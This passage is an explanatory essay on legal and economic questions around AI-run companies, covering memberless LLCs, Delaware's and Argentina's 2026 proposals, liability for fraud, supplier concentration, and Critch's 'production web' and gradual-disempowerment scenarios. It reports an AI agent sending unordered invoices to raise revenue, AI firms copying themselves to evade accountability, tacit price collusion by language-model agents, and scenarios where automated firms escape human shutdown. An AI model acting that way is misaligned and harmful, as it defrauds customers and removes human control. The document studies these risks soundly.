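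2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever the software decides.
3. The person leaves. The LLC now has no members, but the agreement still binds it.

The software controls a legal person without becoming one. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days, so Bayern proposed a second method. The person forms two LLCs with the same kind of agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, but neither has a human owner.

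Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that other states would have to recognise such a company. American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal organisation.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects the memberless LLC, arguing that it conflicts with LLC statutes and basic legal principles about who can be a person. But he accepts that the second method might give an AI effective control. Others expect courts to find some way to prevent either result. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) rejects several versions of this objection, including the idea that judges will refuse because they fear robots taking over the world. No well-known court ruling settles the matter.

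Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that companies without human controllers would greatly increase the threat from AI. LoPucki expects them to do best in crime, where having nobody to punish is an advantage. American states often do not know who controls the companies they register, and in March 2025 the US Treasury made this problem worse by exempting American companies from a rule that would have required them to report their real owners. A company can also move its registration to a more permissive state.

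Memberless companies are unlikely to matter much in the ordinary replacement of established companies by AI, because most founders want the profits and will stay on as owners. Bayern's argument matters more for an AI that has escaped its owner, or for an owner who wants to disappear.

### Proposed laws in 2026

Delaware has drafted the most detailed law for AI-run firms. It would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), with exactly one owner and an AI agent as manager. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that autonomous software will do business anyway and should have a legal identity so that victims have someone to sue. AICs could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial, and officials could suspend them or ask a court to dissolve them.

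The June draft of the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would block both of Bayern's methods for AICs, because an AIC with no owner would dissolve and one AIC could not own another. The AI would have to record every action it took. The company would also need an agent in Delaware to receive legal papers, with a human generally present in the office.

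Critics doubt that the supervision would be independent or open enough. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the scheme's development, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits firms to it. Stan (2026) points out this overlap in *Delaware AIC*. The draft would also keep secret many records that firms submit to the state. Company taxes and fees supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Spotlight Delaware reports that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new type of company as "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". LoPucki warned that a state that earns money from registrations has a reason to offer lenient rules.

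Delaware's bill was still a draft in mid-November 2026, and its supporters expected to introduce it in 2027. Argentina's government had already sent a bill to Congress in May. It would allow companies to operate through AI agents without any employees, as long as their names included the word "Automated", according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Unlike Delaware's draft, the Argentine bill would let single-owner companies own other single-owner companies, which could make the ultimate owners harder to find. Opponents raised concerns about liability, money laundering and jobs, according to Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026). A Senate committee resumed debate on the bill in August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026).

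Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, and other states have considered similar laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These laws do little to stop AI from running a firm, because the company is already a legal person. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would go further and bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. The ban would mainly ensure that a person could be held responsible, because a human manager could still approve the AI's decisions without reading them.

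### Who pays for false invoices

Suppose an owner puts $50,000 into an AI-run firm that sells website maintenance to small businesses. A separate company, the operator, set up and monitors the AI agent, which runs on a model rented from a large AI developer. The agent has orders to raise revenue, so it sends out thousands of $200 invoices for work that nobody ordered, much as one agent did in Bottleneck Labs' trials. Before anyone complains, 1,500 businesses pay a total of $300,000. The firm spends $150,000 on advertising and computing, and the owner withdraws $120,000, which leaves $80,000 in the firm.

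The firm is the easiest party to sue. The businesses paid for something they had not ordered or received, so the firm owes them a refund whatever the AI knew. Extra damages for fraud would be harder to get, because fraud normally requires that someone knew a statement was false. Delaware's draft would address this by presuming that an AI knows whatever it can derive from its data and training, and that it intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

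When the owner took out $120,000, the firm had $200,000 and owed $300,000 in refunds. American law generally lets creditors recover money that an owner takes from a company that cannot pay its debts. Beyond that, the owner is not normally liable for the firm's debts, so the owner's other savings are safe unless the owner took part in the scheme, ignored warnings or treated the firm's money as personal money.

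The operator might have to pay if it ignored clear signs of trouble, but American courts often reject negligence claims from strangers who have lost only money. The firm could instead sue the operator for breach of contract, and the firm's creditors would benefit from any damages it won.

The model supplier is the hardest party to hold liable. It has no contract with the victims, and its terms of service usually make the customer responsible for how the model behaves. Product liability law mostly covers injury and property damage, not purely financial losses. New European rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, but they don't cover purely financial losses either. In October 2026 a Democrat in the US House of Representatives proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down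 On AI Harms*.

| Defendant | Main ground for a claim | What victims might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | It took payment for nothing | The $80,000 it still has |
| Owner, for the withdrawal | The firm could not pay its debts at the time | $120,000 |
| Owner, personally | Taking part or ignoring warnings | Up to the remaining $100,000 |
| Operator | Breach of contract, or knowingly helping | Up to the remaining $100,000 |
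| Model supplier | Knowing about the fault and hiding it | Probably nothing |

Without proof that a person did something wrong, the businesses would recover $200,000, or 67 cents for each dollar they paid, before legal costs. Because no business would sue alone over $200, they would have to bring a joint case or rely on a public prosecutor.

The victims might do better under Delaware's draft, which requires an AIC's assets to exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the state. If that minimum were $100,000, the firm would need more than $400,000, and it has only $80,000. The owner must add whatever is missing, and creditors can enforce this duty, so a literal reading of the draft would make the owner pay for everything.

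That protection does little if the owner is a company with no assets. Only companies and similar entities could apply to join the trial. They would have to prove that they had enough capital when they applied, but they could spend it later. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the owners' protection from liability excessively generous. In October, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware for its safety assessments and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation.

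Owners who cannot lose much have a reason to take risks. Suppose an owner puts $50,000 into a firm that has a 90% chance of earning $100,000 and a 10% chance of causing $2 million of harm. If the owner can lose only the $50,000, the owner gains $85,000 on average. Counting all the harm, the average result is a loss of $110,000. Ordinary companies have the same problem, but a human manager who could go to prison has a personal reason to refuse such a risk.

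Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes two researchers' warning that AI-run firms could also copy themselves to avoid accountability. If a court dissolved the invoicing firm, a new company could carry on with the same AI and customer list but none of the debts. Courts can make a new company pay if it is really the old one under another name, but this would be harder if copies opened every week under different owners.

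### Many firms, one supplier

If AI-based entrants replace established companies, an industry could have many competing firms that all depend on one AI developer. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. A hundred accountancy practices with 1% each score only 100. But if 80 of them use one developer's model and two other developers supply ten each, the market for models scores 80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600.

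The dominant developer could raise its price to all 80 practices at once. It could also open its own accountancy service and give that service better terms. European and American law can stop a dominant company from abusing its position, but authorities must first show that it is dominant, and such cases usually take years.

A shared model could also lead firms to charge similar, high prices. Competition law mainly forbids agreements between rivals. If 80 practices separately ask the same model what to charge and get similar answers, they may not have made an agreement. In a simulation published in 2024, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on a language model settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

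Authorities have a stronger case if the supplier passes private information between rivals. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It settled in November 2025 on terms that limit how RealPage can use competing landlords' recent private data.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit a supplier's power. Suppose a practice could run one for $20,000 a year, but would have to pay staff another $25,000 to correct its extra mistakes. The leading developer could then charge about $45,000 a year, plus a little for the trouble of switching, before the practice would leave. This maximum price falls as open models improve. Developers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model from customers who have already downloaded it.

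The best open-weight models were some months behind the leading ones in late 2026. That delay hardly matters in bookkeeping once a model is good enough, but it matters more in trades where customers always want the best available, such as software security. Open models still need chips and data centres, which a few companies supply. Many of the strongest open models come from China, so governments could restrict their use.

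### The production web

Competition between AI-run firms could be healthy in every market and still leave people worse off, according to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, he describes a "production web" of automated companies that develops in stages:

1. Companies let software take over management because it makes better and faster decisions. Those that refuse fall behind.
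2. Highly automated companies increasingly trade with each other. Between them they come to cover materials, construction, power and robot-based manufacturing, so they no longer need anything from human-run firms.
3. They replace their remaining workers and start using digital currencies, because banks are too slow. Regulators can no longer follow what they are doing.
4. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they cause harm.
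5. People eventually realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies and cannot shut them down. The companies go on using up resources that people need, such as farmland and clean water.

This can happen without any single company intending it, because a company that slows down out of caution loses customers to a less cautious rival. Critch's story begins with existing companies automating themselves, but new AI-run firms would increase the pressure in the first stage. These new firms would have no staff who remembered how to do the work without AI.

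Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the outcome depends on AI systems that do not really do what their owners want, because an AI that served its owners well would warn them that the economy was heading towards disaster and help them agree on a way to stop it. This reply is more convincing for the last stage than for the earlier ones, since hardly any owner wants to die. But an owner may want the firm to pollute or avoid regulators, and the firms' AIs could together cause harm even if each served its own owner faithfully.

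The third stage also seems easier to prevent than the story suggests. A large group of companies that stopped using banks would be easy to notice, and it would still need land, electricity and property rights that governments protect. Governments could refuse that protection if they acted before their citizens relied on the companies for food and power.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but apply it to governments and culture as well as companies. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people:

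1. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and deciding where to work.
2. They also have influence because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. As AI does more of this work, institutions can do without people, and those that rely on AI outcompete the rest.
4. People's deliberate influence then weakens too. Someone without a wage has less to spend, and a strike by workers who are not needed has no effect.
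5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that earn most of the money can pay for lobbying and media that favour them.
6. In the end, people may have too little power left to reverse the change.

Every step in this account could be a reasonable choice by a manager, a voter or an official. Unlike many accounts of AI risk, it does not require an AI to rebel or deceive anyone.

The most disputed step in the argument is that governments will serve people less if they need them less. Oil-funded governments provide some evidence for this, since many of them depend little on taxes and give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that institutions can keep serving people they don't need for revenue if strong rules are already in place. It is less clear that those rules would last if governments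 also no longer needed people as soldiers and officials.

Fast replacement would make the third step happen sooner. An established company that switched to AI might keep some of its staff for years, and they could object to a decision or take over if the AI failed. A new company run by AI would start without such staff. As these new companies grew, governments would also come to depend less on taxes from workers.

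### The levers that remain

People have several ways to control AI-run firms, and would not automatically lose these powers as such firms grow. Owners can replace the AI or close the company. Customers can leave, courts can freeze bank accounts, and governments can withdraw licences, impose taxes or cut off electricity.

An owner who switches to a slower, human-run method may lose the business to a rival, so owners can safely switch only if the same rules apply to everyone. Control by shareholders would also not amount to control by the public, because the richest tenth of American households hold almost nine tenths of all the shares that households own. Customers' power depends on having money to spend, and many people who lost their wages would need to get that money from benefits or investments.

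The most hopeful reply is that AI will take decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because courts and legislatures could then correct mistakes along the way. The poor results of AI-run businesses in trials also suggest that there is still some time, but how much depends on the speed of replacement. If AI-run firms started with 1% of a market and their output doubled every year relative to everyone else's, they would have about 5% by the end of a 30-month trial like Delaware's. If legislators then took another 30 months to pass a law, the firms would have 24%. At a diffusion speed of 0.15 a year, they would have only 2% after the same five years.

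Governments have begun to discuss common rules. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI.

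An international agreement could help with the problem that Critch describes, because a country that restricts AI-run firms on its own may lose business to one that does not. But within a company, human control would require more than a named owner who can switch off the AI. The owner of an accountancy firm will hesitate to do that if its 10,000 clients have nobody else who can prepare their accounts. Before such a firm grows too large to stop, regulators could require it to keep records that another supplier can read and to practise handing over its work.
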